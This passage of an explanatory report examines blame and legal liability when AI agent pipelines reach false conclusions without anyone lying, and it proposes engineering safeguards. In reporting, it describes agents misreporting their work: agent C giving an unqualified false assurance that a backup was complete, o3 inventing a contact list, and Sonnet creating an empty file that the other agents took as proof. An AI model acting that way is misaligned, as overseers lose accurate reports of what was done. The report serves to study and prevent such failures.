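The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He had received a briefing that mentioned the need for new legislation, but when the cabinet proposal indicated that none was needed, he did not ask why. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and later took no substantial action when she received information about the illegality. In September 2024 the Australian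 Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

Robodebt is only partly a case in which no one lied. Inferring debts from annual tax records could have misled everyone without any dishonesty. But the commission found that officials let a misleading proposal go forward, and that the scheme survived because people did not act on what they had heard. An investigator who looked only at the tax records, which were accurate, would have missed this.

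Some of these theories fit this case better than others. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise, because the system did not learn and its output was easy to predict. The case did involve the problem of many hands, but Thompson's narrower questions can be answered. Responsibility was fragmented in Braham and van Hees's sense, with a minister answerable for not asking a question and a department for leaving advice in draft. The case also resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the impact fell on the recipients, who had even less control than an operator would.

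It is harder to say whether the government lied to people like Ana. Lackey's definition would require a significant share of the responsible officials to have believed that the debts were false, but the knowledge was scattered across two departments. The cabinet proposal fails Hormio's test more clearly, because it contradicted the lawyers' advice without a coherent explanation. The government has paid as a group agent, but the money came from taxpayers, including some who had received the letters. This is Thompson's reason for not holding only the organisation responsible.

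### Duties before the harm

Thompson draws a practical lesson from the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", so readers could not tell whose job needed to change. Thompson recommends naming people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure, and giving them the independence and information to do it. If the structure later fails, everyone knows who should have been watching it. Thompson admits that this involves even more people, but their tasks are clearly defined.

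In a pipeline, the first duty falls on whoever decides what a report will count as evidence for. Designers should run the implication test on that step, starting with ordinary cases. Testing the case of one part-year worker would have exposed the fault in averaging. Designers also should not rely on the people who could be harmed to find the error, especially when those people have the fewest records.

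Deployers, the companies and agencies that put a system to use, decide what happens when its output is wrong. They owe the person nearest the harm the information and authority to refuse. If they replace staff with AI agents, they should list what the staff used to check and assign each check to someone. They also read the developer's published warnings, and they should not dismiss a warning about cases where the model fails because it is usually right.

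Robodebt most clearly shows the duty of people who receive warnings. They cannot investigate every warning, as the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island showed, but their duty to investigate grows with the possible harm, the warner's expertise and the ease of finding out. All three are high when a lawyer doubts the legality of hundreds of thousands of debts, and the government could have asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion in 2015. Whoever receives such a doubt should get it answered, record their reasons if they go ahead, and pass it to anyone about to rely on the assumption it questions.

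## Who is legally liable when no one lied?

Anyone who wants compensation for the 60 lost records needs a legal claim, even if it is clear who was to blame. Fraud generally requires somebody to have been dishonest, even when a false assurance caused the loss. English judges have argued since at least 1840 about cases in which one person knew the truth and another, who didn't, made the false statement.

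To compare the rules, suppose the company bought its three agents from one supplier and its storage from another, and the loss cost it $60,000. An engineer at the agents' supplier knew that the storage service only queued requests and that its error log ran an hour late, but nobody had told C.

### One person knew and another spoke

In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), the owner of a furnished house knew there was a brothel next door, but the owner's agent did not. The agent told a prospective tenant that there was no objection to the house. The tenant agreed to take it, then found out about the brothel and backed out. When the owner sued, the tenant argued that the agreement had been obtained by fraud. Most of the judges disagreed, because the agent had believed the statement and the owner had not authorised it. The result would have been different if the owner had deliberately used an ignorant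 agent to mislead the tenant.

*Derry v Peek* (1889) settled what fraud requires in English law. The speaker must know the statement is false, lack belief in its truth, or make it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if the speaker had poor grounds for it.

In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the Court of Appeal applied this to a married couple who had bought a bungalow for £2,400. The seller's estate agent, Skinner, had told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and the bungalow turned out to have settled four times before. The trial judge thought it wasn't good enough security for any loan. The seller, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's statement false, but he had not authorised the statement and did not know Skinner was making it.

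The couple argued that a principal and an agent are one in law, so the court could combine Strain's knowledge with Skinner's words. They relied on *Pearson (S.) & Son Ltd v Dublin Corporation*, a 1907 House of Lords case in which the Lord Chancellor said that "it does not signify which of them made the incriminated statement". The Court of Appeal answered that *Pearson* concerned an allegation of real fraud that had reached its victim through an innocent person. Strain and Skinner were both innocent, and in the trial judge's words there is "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent" to produce dishonesty.

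That judge, Patrick Devlin, also distinguished at trial in *Armstrong v Strain* between facts a person has stored away after being told them and facts they are fully conscious of. Only conscious knowledge can make a speaker fraudulent. The distinction suits AI agents fairly well, because they can overlook information they have received.

The rule has two limits. First, a principal who keeps an agent ignorant so that the agent will mislead someone commits fraud, much as a company's directors can make it lie through an uninformed spokesperson. Devlin considered whether Strain had done this and acquitted him "with reservations", having disbelieved some of his evidence. Second, one of the appeal judges said that if a company officer writes something untrue while many colleagues know the facts, a court may well find that the officer did not believe the statement or was reckless about its truth.

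The backup company would therefore probably lose a fraud claim against the agents' supplier. The engineer knew about the delay but did not know what C was reporting to the operator, and C had no information about the delay. The company would have a much better case if the supplier's managers had left the delay out of C's instructions to make its reports sound more reassuring.

A court might disregard C's beliefs, because C is not a legal person. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two parties' trading programs had automatically exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide who had known about the mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. Those programs always did the same thing with the same input. C's message is harder to trace to anything its developers had in mind.

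### Adding up what employees know

American courts have been more willing to combine what different employees know, at least when a company fails to do something the law requires. The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer gave a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in one bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

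The jury convicted the bank of 31 violations but acquitted the customer and two former head tellers. The trial judge had told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape a duty because it has divided the work, and with it the knowledge, among its employees. LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, says a jury can find that a company broke the law willfully based on either its employees' collective knowledge or its "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

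The second route matters because adding together what employees know doesn't produce an intention. Three employees who each know part of a rule do not between them have a plan to break it. But indifference can show in how a company is run, for instance in whether it trained its tellers or followed up on missing reports.

If the same reasoning applied to the backup, the supplier would count as knowing what its engineer knew, and perhaps also what A had recorded about the requests. Together these facts show that "done" and "no errors" did not establish that the copies existed, but not that 60 copies were missing. Nobody knew that until the log was up to date, and the doctrine can only combine what people already know. The doctrine would help a prosecutor most if a statute required the supplier to verify copies before a deletion, because the supplier could not then defend itself by saying that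 no single employee knew both the rule and the facts.

### Can a company intend to deceive investors?

A similar dispute arises when investors sue a company over false public statements. They must show scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. Since 1995, their complaint has also had to state facts that support a strong inference of scienter, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Investors can often tell that a statement was false without knowing who inside the company knew it.

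The Fifth Circuit took the strict view in *Southland Securities Corporation v. INSpire Insurance Solutions Inc* (2004). INSpire sold software and administrative services to insurers. Grabill's *Southland Securities Corp. v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* recounts that investors accused the company and its executives of many misleading statements and pointed to the officers' well-timed sales of shares. The court held that a company's state of mind is that of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, and that what other employees knew doesn't count. The court also refused to presume that statements in company documents came from the executives who ran the business, a position the Fifth Circuit (2008) repeated.

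Two other appeal courts took a less strict view in 2008. In *Dynex*, investors had bought bonds backed by loans on mobile homes and alleged that the company had hidden how carelessly it made the loans. The Second Circuit held that investors can sometimes show a company's scienter without identifying the guilty individual. It still ruled against these investors at that stage, because their complaint did not support a strong inference that anyone whose intent counted as the company's had acted with scienter.

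In *Tellabs*, a maker of network equipment told investors that demand was strong while sales of its main product were falling. The Seventh Circuit allowed the case to continue, but warned against inferring a collective intent to deceive, because a false statement can result from a series of acts by individually innocent people. The court said the inference would be safe if, for example, General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when the true number was zero, because somebody senior enough to know better must have approved the announcement.

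Suppose the agents' supplier tells investors that its agents have never lost a customer's data, and the engineer knows about the 60 lost records. Under *Southland*, the engineer's knowledge matters only if the engineer contributed to the statement. Under *Dynex*, the investors could sue without naming anyone, but they would still need facts suggesting that a responsible person knew. The *Tellabs* example would help the investors if the agents had lost nearly every customer's data, but it would hardly help them if the agents had lost 60 records out of millions.

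The courts disagree less than the phrase "collective scienter" suggests. *Dynex* and *Tellabs* relax what investors must show about who was dishonest, but neither lets them prove a company committed fraud by combining what innocent employees knew. The Second Circuit made this clearer in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020). Some employees allegedly knew that surgical gowns had failed tests while executives praised the gowns in public. The investors lost because they had not connected those employees' knowledge to the executives' statements.

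The strict rule does create a bad incentive for companies to keep their spokespeople away from anyone who knows about problems. If investors can prove that a company did this deliberately, they have an ordinary fraud case, but the proof is likely to be in documents they cannot yet see.

### A chatbot's false answer

The couple who bought the bungalow would have a better claim today, and they would not need to prove that anyone lied. Their lawyer wanted to argue negligence, but an earlier decision prevented the Court of Appeal from considering it. The House of Lords removed that obstacle in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) by accepting that a person can owe a duty of care when giving information that someone else will rely on. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a buyer misled into a contract can also recover damages from the seller, unless the seller proves they had reasonable grounds to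 believe the statement.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied negligent misrepresentation to a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website said that a customer could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

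Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and held that the airline had to take reasonable care over everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

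This was a small claims decision that binds no other court, and the tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked. But the decision shows how little a claimant may need to prove. Moffatt didn't have to show what the chatbot believed or which employee had made a mistake.

The backup company could likewise argue that C's supplier should have taken reasonable care before C gave an unqualified assurance. But it would have difficulty showing that it was reasonable to rely on that assurance, because the operator worked for a business that had chosen to automate a deletion, whereas an airline passenger is a consumer with a simple question. If the supplier had warned that its agents might pass on unverified claims, a court could well decide that the company should have checked. If the company had built the pipeline itself, it could sue nobody over C's message except, perhaps, the developer of the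 underlying model.

### Europe's new product liability rules

In a product liability claim, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software.

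| Issue | Rule in the revised directive |
|---|---|
| Software | It is a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Free and open-source software from outside a commercial activity is exempt |
| Disclosure | If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets |
| Presumed defect | The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use |
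| Complex cases | If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, its causal link to the damage, or both are likely |
| Several liable companies | The claimant can recover the full amount from any of them |

Defendants can rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability in some circumstances, for example if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove that defence. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise from its own later software updates.

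The rules on evidence would greatly help someone in the backup company's position, because the logs that explain a false report usually belong to the suppliers. But the company could not use these rules to claim for its 1,000 customer records, because only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it covers lost data only if the owner did not use the data for professional purposes. A family that spent €2,000 on recovering its photographs after the same accident might have a claim.

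The family also cannot sue under the directive itself. It would have to sue under the national law that implements the directive, which each member state must adopt by 9 December. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. Anyone bringing a claim in the first months therefore needs to check the country's current statute as well as the directive.

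Companies and other claimants not covered by the directive must rely on contracts and national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents. One unsolved problem is how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

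### "The AI did it on its own"

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule would have barred Air Canada's argument about its chatbot.

The law creates no new grounds for liability. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with others. The agents' supplier could not defend itself by saying that C chose its own words, but it could argue that the storage service's log was misleading and that the operator should have asked for a count. These arguments are the most likely to matter when no one lied.

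The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, goes further in its model bills for US states. One would bar the defence of autonomy and make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so that victims would not have to prove a defect. Another would treat these AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else had substantially altered the model. The second bill would be more useful to the backup company because it is not limited to catastrophes, but the company would still have to prove that the defect was in the model and not in the way the agents were connected.

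The broadest proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, short for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published it as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, and Congress has not enacted it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

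The clause fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits the backup case. C only sent a false message to a customer's employee, who then deleted the files. The people whose records disappeared are third parties, but a court would have to decide whether C's message counts as an action against them. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another plan, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

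### When the fault lies between two suppliers

Suppose the backup company sues both suppliers. The storage supplier shows that its documentation defined "accepted" as queued and allowed an hour for failures to reach the log. The agents' supplier shows that it promised to send requests and summarise the replies, and did so. If both are right, neither has broken its contract, and the company will probably bear the $60,000 itself, because it connected the two products and nobody had promised it a complete backup.

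A negligence claim may fail, because many American courts do not let a business use negligence law to recover purely financial losses that it could have dealt with in a contract. But if one supplier had agreed to deliver a working backup from end to end, that supplier would have to pay even if the fault lay in the other supplier's log. It could then try to recover the money from the other supplier.

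A consumer has a stronger claim under the new European rules. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A company selling a backup agent would struggle to argue that it never expected a storage service to queue requests. But the maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product containing it. If a court found each product safe enough by itself and the combination unforeseeable, the consumer would also get nothing.

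When two suppliers are both liable, the method of dividing the loss decides who suffers if one of them cannot pay. Suppose a court puts 70% of the fault on the agents' supplier and 30% on a storage supplier that has since gone bankrupt:

| Rule | Agents' supplier pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability: each owes the full amount | $60,000 | $0 |
| Several liability: each owes only its own share | $42,000 | $18,000 |

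American states differ on which liability rule applies. A summary of the first model bill by the Future of Life Institute describes joint and several liability combined with a right to recover money from other developers according to their causal contribution. This protects the victim, but the suppliers still have to agree on their shares, which can change depending on how many omissions someone lists.

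Contracts can settle much of this in advance. A supplier can guarantee what its status reports mean, or promise to cover the customer's losses if they prove false. More often, the contract leaves the loss with the customer. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to a year's fees and exclude lost data. If the company paid $1,000 a month for its agents, such a limit would leave it with at least $48,000 of the loss, even if the supplier had clearly been negligent.

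A contract cannot shift every liability. *Pearson* established that nobody can use a clause to escape liability for their own fraud, but left open whether an innocent principal could, in clear enough words, exclude liability for an agent's fraud. A company also cannot contract out of the European directive's protection for injured people. And an agreement between the backup company and its suppliers does not bind the customers whose records are gone. They can still bring whatever claims they have against the company, which may then be able to recover no more than $12,000 from the suppliers.

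## Which changes to a pipeline prevent false conclusions?

The backup company may recover little of its loss from its suppliers, so it has good reason to rebuild the pipeline. It could make five changes, one at a time. The first alone would have saved the 60 records, and the other four deal with errors that the first doesn't fix.

| Change | Error it removes from the backup | What can still go wrong |
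|---|---|---|
| Compare the stored copies with the originals before deleting anything | The operator deletes records that have no copy | C still tells everyone else that the backup is complete |
| Replace "done" and "no errors" with fuller records | C mistakes accepted requests for copies, and an empty log for success | C can overlook a field or leave it out of a summary |
| Pass on doubts along with conclusions | C is 70% confident but sounds certain | C may be confident and wrong |
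| Put one component in charge of the record | Nobody follows a request after the service accepts it | That component can make mistakes too |
| Plant failures and compare the final reports | The company discovers a weakness only through a real loss | The next real fault may be one that nobody planted |

### Reading the copies back

Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* considers a program that moves a file from one computer to another. A disk can return wrong data, software can miscopy it, the network can lose part of it, and either computer can crash during the transfer. A designer could make every step more reliable but would still depend on software that other people wrote.

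Checking the result is simpler. The program stores the file with a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents that would almost certainly change if they did. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it back. The transfer counts as complete only if the two values match.

This is an example of their end-to-end argument, which holds that some guarantees can come only from the programs at the two ends of a connection, because only those programs contain the details of what the task requires. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to application programs. They needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, which only that program could provide. Similarly, A's 1,000 replies of "202 Accepted" confirmed only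 that the requests had arrived.

Checking every step can create false confidence. One network at MIT used a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and a faulty one swapped two bytes about once per million bytes. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

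In the rebuilt backup, the program that deletes the originals would first read each copy back from storage and compare checksums, so the deletion would no longer depend on what A meant by "done". The program would delete 940 originals, keep the other 60 and request those copies again.

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly required control rooms to show directly whether relief and safety valves were open or closed, so that operators would not have to infer this from the signal sent to the valve. The requirement was an engineering judgement and does not show how many misreadings such a change prevents.

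Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that Cemri and colleagues achieved a 15.6% improvement with AI agents by adding a check against the team's overall objective. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested something closer to a read-back. They damaged messages between agents and had software fetch the evidence again whenever a check found it incomplete or inconsistent. On one set of tasks, this raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when part of a message was missing, and from 33.3% to 77.8% when its meaning had changed. The success rate was also 77.8% without any planted fault, so fetching the evidence again undid the damage but did not correct the agents' other mistakes.

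A read-back works only if the fault does not affect it too. In teams that passed evidence along a single path, the protection rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, and none of 18 when it also affected the replacement. B would have learned nothing new by checking its empty log again a minute later.

### A record with room for "unknown"

The read-back protects the originals, but other people may still read A's note. Suppose A finished sending its requests at 22:04. It could replace "done" with a record that the company updates after the read-back:

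| Field | Old note | New record at 22:05 | Updated record at 23:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "done" | The service accepted 1,000 requests | 940 copies match their originals |
| Scope | Not stated | Customer records 1 to 1,000 | Customer records 1 to 1,000 |
| True as of | Not stated | 22:04 | 23:08 |
| Evidence | Not stated | 1,000 replies of "202 Accepted" | Checksums of copies read from storage |
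| Missing or damaged copies | Not stated | Unknown | 60, listed by number |
| Safe to delete all originals? | Not stated | Unknown | No |

The most useful entry at 22:05 is "unknown", because it shows that nobody has checked for missing copies. With the old note, C had to guess whether any were missing.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends "structured handoffs" between agents. In its invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, and a booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are visibly empty, so the booking agent asks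 for the missing details.

A form that requires evidence helps only if its reader rejects incomplete submissions. In one run by Zhou and colleagues, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the agent assigned to verify it accepted it anyway. The team's final answer was right, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because the answer lacked the required evidence.

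In the main test of protective measures, 106 runs failed without protection. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates fixed 68% of these, and checking the evidence fixed the other 32%, with no overlap. A company that only makes its agents retry would therefore miss the faults that checking the evidence fixes.

A "true as of" field would have exposed B's mistake, but the test did not show whether recording times helps in general. The researchers also replayed outdated messages, but the agents completed those tasks even without protection, so the test could not show an improvement.

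### Keeping the doubt attached

C may still have doubts that no field covers. Shi and colleagues found that describing an agent's doubt in words helps the next component recognise an uncertain answer. They also report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the component receiving it, for every model they tested.

They argue that uncertainty should be part of the interface contract, and that an agent should report what kind of doubt it has as well as how much. For example, an ambiguous request calls for asking the user, while weak evidence calls for another search. C could tell the operator that the backup was about 70% likely to be complete, that neither note included a count of the copies, and that counting them would settle the question. The last point is the most useful because the operator can act on it.

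Shi and colleagues propose measuring how often the next component wrongly accepts a doubtful result and how often it retries and succeeds. These measurements would show whether people and agents use the warnings they receive.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what can happen when messages lose their qualifiers. The researchers planted 15 kinds of fault in three teams of AI agents. In one kind, a language model rewrote messages by inserting false facts, inventing reasoning steps or removing qualifiers such as "likely". With this fault, MetaGPT, a team that writes software, completed only 45% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when it ran on GPT-5, and 23% on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers did not test the removal of qualifiers separately, so false facts may have caused most of the failures.

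### One component in charge of the record

For up to an hour, nobody was responsible for a failed copy. The company could have one program keep a list of the 1,000 records and mark each as requested, stored or verified. The other agents would send it evidence but could not edit the list. C would report from the list, and the deletion program would remove only originals marked as verified. Ordinary software could keep the list and, unlike a language model, would not paraphrase the entries.

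The evidence for this arrangement is only indirect. The single agent that ran the Helios simulation kept an accurate record, but it replaced the other agents, whereas the backup would leave them in place. In *MAS-FIRE*, MetaGPT's agents shared a pool of messages and kept over 90% of their successes when the researchers removed important information. Camel, a pair of agents that pass information back and forth, kept about 67%. Jia and colleagues credit the shared pool, but MetaGPT was writing code and Camel was shopping on a simulated website, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

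A shared record can also make an error harder to remove. The Australian report describes four AI agents organising an event in 2025 as part of a public experiment called AI Village. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

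The report suggests labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, though it warns that none of its remedies is "a clean fix". A record keeper that required evidence for each entry could have rejected the empty file.

Giving agents the same information is not enough to prevent false conclusions if an agent still has to interpret it. Meiklejohn describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the right information but systematically failed to combine it into a correct answer. The backup company should therefore have the program count the copies, so that C only has to report the total.

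### Planting failures

The company could run the system-level test on the rebuilt pipeline and compare C's reports with and without the 60 planted failures. If the two sets of reports are the same, they give the operator no information about failed copies. The original pipeline would have failed this comparison, because A and B would have written the same notes either way.

The choice of fault matters a lot. Zhou and colleagues planted faults in more than 15,000 runs and recorded whether each failure was silent, meaning the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble.

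| Planted fault | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence was missing | 76.2% |
| The message's meaning had changed | 26.3% |
| An old message replaced the current one | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrived | 0% |
| The evidence missed its deadline | 0% |

A company that plants only lost and late messages when it tests its pipeline would conclude that the pipeline gives ample warning. The backup failure was more like the first row, since every expected message arrived and nothing showed that facts were missing.

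Testers should also check whether agents accepted incorrect evidence, even when the final report is correct. In one set of tests, some teams had a second path for evidence and completed every task despite the faults. But an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs, so many of them would probably have failed without the second path.

In a broader comparison, adding a second path for evidence corrected 19.3–27.0% of failures, while changing the model corrected at most 4.5%. The test was biased towards the second path because the researchers often planted the fault where that path would bypass it. A real fault such as B's slow log could affect both paths. The researchers also tested only three models and three team designs, all built with the same framework.

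A more capable model can be a worse checker. Jia and colleagues instructed the checking agent in one team to trust another agent unconditionally, then planted errors in that agent's work. The team kept only 6% of its successes with GPT-5, which followed the instruction, but 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it. Jia and colleagues recommend adding checkpoints between steps and comparing several independent sources, but they tested neither.

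The tools for such tests are still developing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that plants faults and keeps matching records of normal and faulty runs, but engineers have to compare the records themselves. *Aegis* planted errors in successful runs to produce 9,533 failed ones with a known culprit, which researchers can use to train programs that attribute blame. Such programs may do worse on real failures, since at least one found planted errors far more easily than natural ones.

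### When the agents belong to different organisations

The company can make all these changes if it controls every agent. It has less power when other organisations run some of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations by how much common governance the agents share, and they would leave the backup company with quite different options:

| Who governs the agents | What the rules depend on | What the backup company could do |
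|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its own authority | Choose the record format, keep every log and plant faults anywhere |
| Several organisations under shared rules | A joint agreement or a platform's terms | Negotiate the format, access to logs and joint tests |
| No common authority | Voluntary standards, if there are any | Treat every status as unverified and check the result itself |

A company can misjudge which situation it is in. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

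For a single organisation, the report recommends logging every action and handoff, giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, and naming a person accountable for it. It also recommends checking an agent's authority at every sensitive action, because a message from another agent does not prove that anyone approved the request. The deletion program would then need its own permission to delete, whatever C had told it. These controls remain useful when agents belong to different organisations, but they then depend on shared identity and logging systems that no single company can impose.

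A storage supplier may also prefer to guarantee only that it accepted a request, since a stronger promise could cost it money. Fuller records may conflict with the report's advice to give agents only the information they are allowed to pass on. A checksum is a partial solution, because the supplier can return it without revealing customer records to another agent. But the supplier has to calculate it from the stored copy rather than just return the value it received with the request.

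The report offers these controls as options and leaves each organisation to decide which are worth using. Few of the companies consulted for it in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents into teams. Those that did usually passed on the original request in full, sometimes with a structured form, which left little room for misunderstanding. Much of the advice about agents from different organisations therefore concerns systems that are still uncommon.

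### What the checks cost

Reading every copy back takes time and roughly doubles the data that the company transfers. Zhou and colleagues reduced similar extra work by fetching evidence again only when a check found a problem. When nothing was wrong, this saved two web requests per run (13–15%) compared with always fetching it again, and the agents were just as successful. But this method works only if the first check detects the problem. A check that counted "done" as sufficient evidence would never have triggered a read-back, so it is safer to read every copy back before an irreversible step such as deletion.

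Extra checks can also make other steps unnecessary. Saltzer and colleagues built a storage system, SWALLOW, that confirmed when it had stored data safely. This made separate delivery confirmations unnecessary, and removing them halved the number of messages. The backup company could similarly retire B, because if it compares the copies, the deletion no longer depends on the error log.

Some early checks are still worth keeping because they save time. Suppose a network loses one message in a hundred. A file that needs 100 messages arrives whole 37% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 messages arrives whole less than once in 20,000 attempts. A program that checked only the finished file would have to start the larger transfer again almost every time.

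Warnings use up people's attention. If the operator has to approve every backup and nearly all are fine, approval becomes a habit. The Australian report recommends limiting each reviewer's workload, letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions, and sending irreversible ones to a person. It also suggests mixing known failures into the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. In the rebuilt backup, the deletion program could process matching copies by itself and call the operator only when some are missing. This relaxes the report's advice on irreversible actions, so it is reasonable only if the comparison is reliable.

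That comparison adds another handoff, and as Perrow warned, a safeguard can fail in new ways. If the program only counted files, 1,000 empty files would pass. The company therefore has to apply the implication test to the comparison too.

### Clearer contracts, clearer fault

Under the old contract, A could defend its use of "done" and C could defend its reading of the word. If A had instead recorded the number of missing copies as unknown, and C had still told the operator that every record was backed up, the error would have been C's. If A had recorded 1,000 readable copies after receiving only "202 Accepted", the error would have been A's. An investigator could identify either error from the records without first deciding what "done" meant.

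The Australian report also recommends logging both the message and what each agent inferred from it. In the backup case, such a log could have shown when C inferred "copied" from "accepted". It would be weaker evidence of what C believed, because a model's account of its reasoning is not always accurate.

Clear records help less when harm results from many individually reasonable actions, since no single entry is wrong. Clear records can also make suppliers more cautious. A supplier that expects to pay for false guarantees may mark most fields as "unknown". The company would then have to check the copies itself or pay the supplier for a stronger guarantee.
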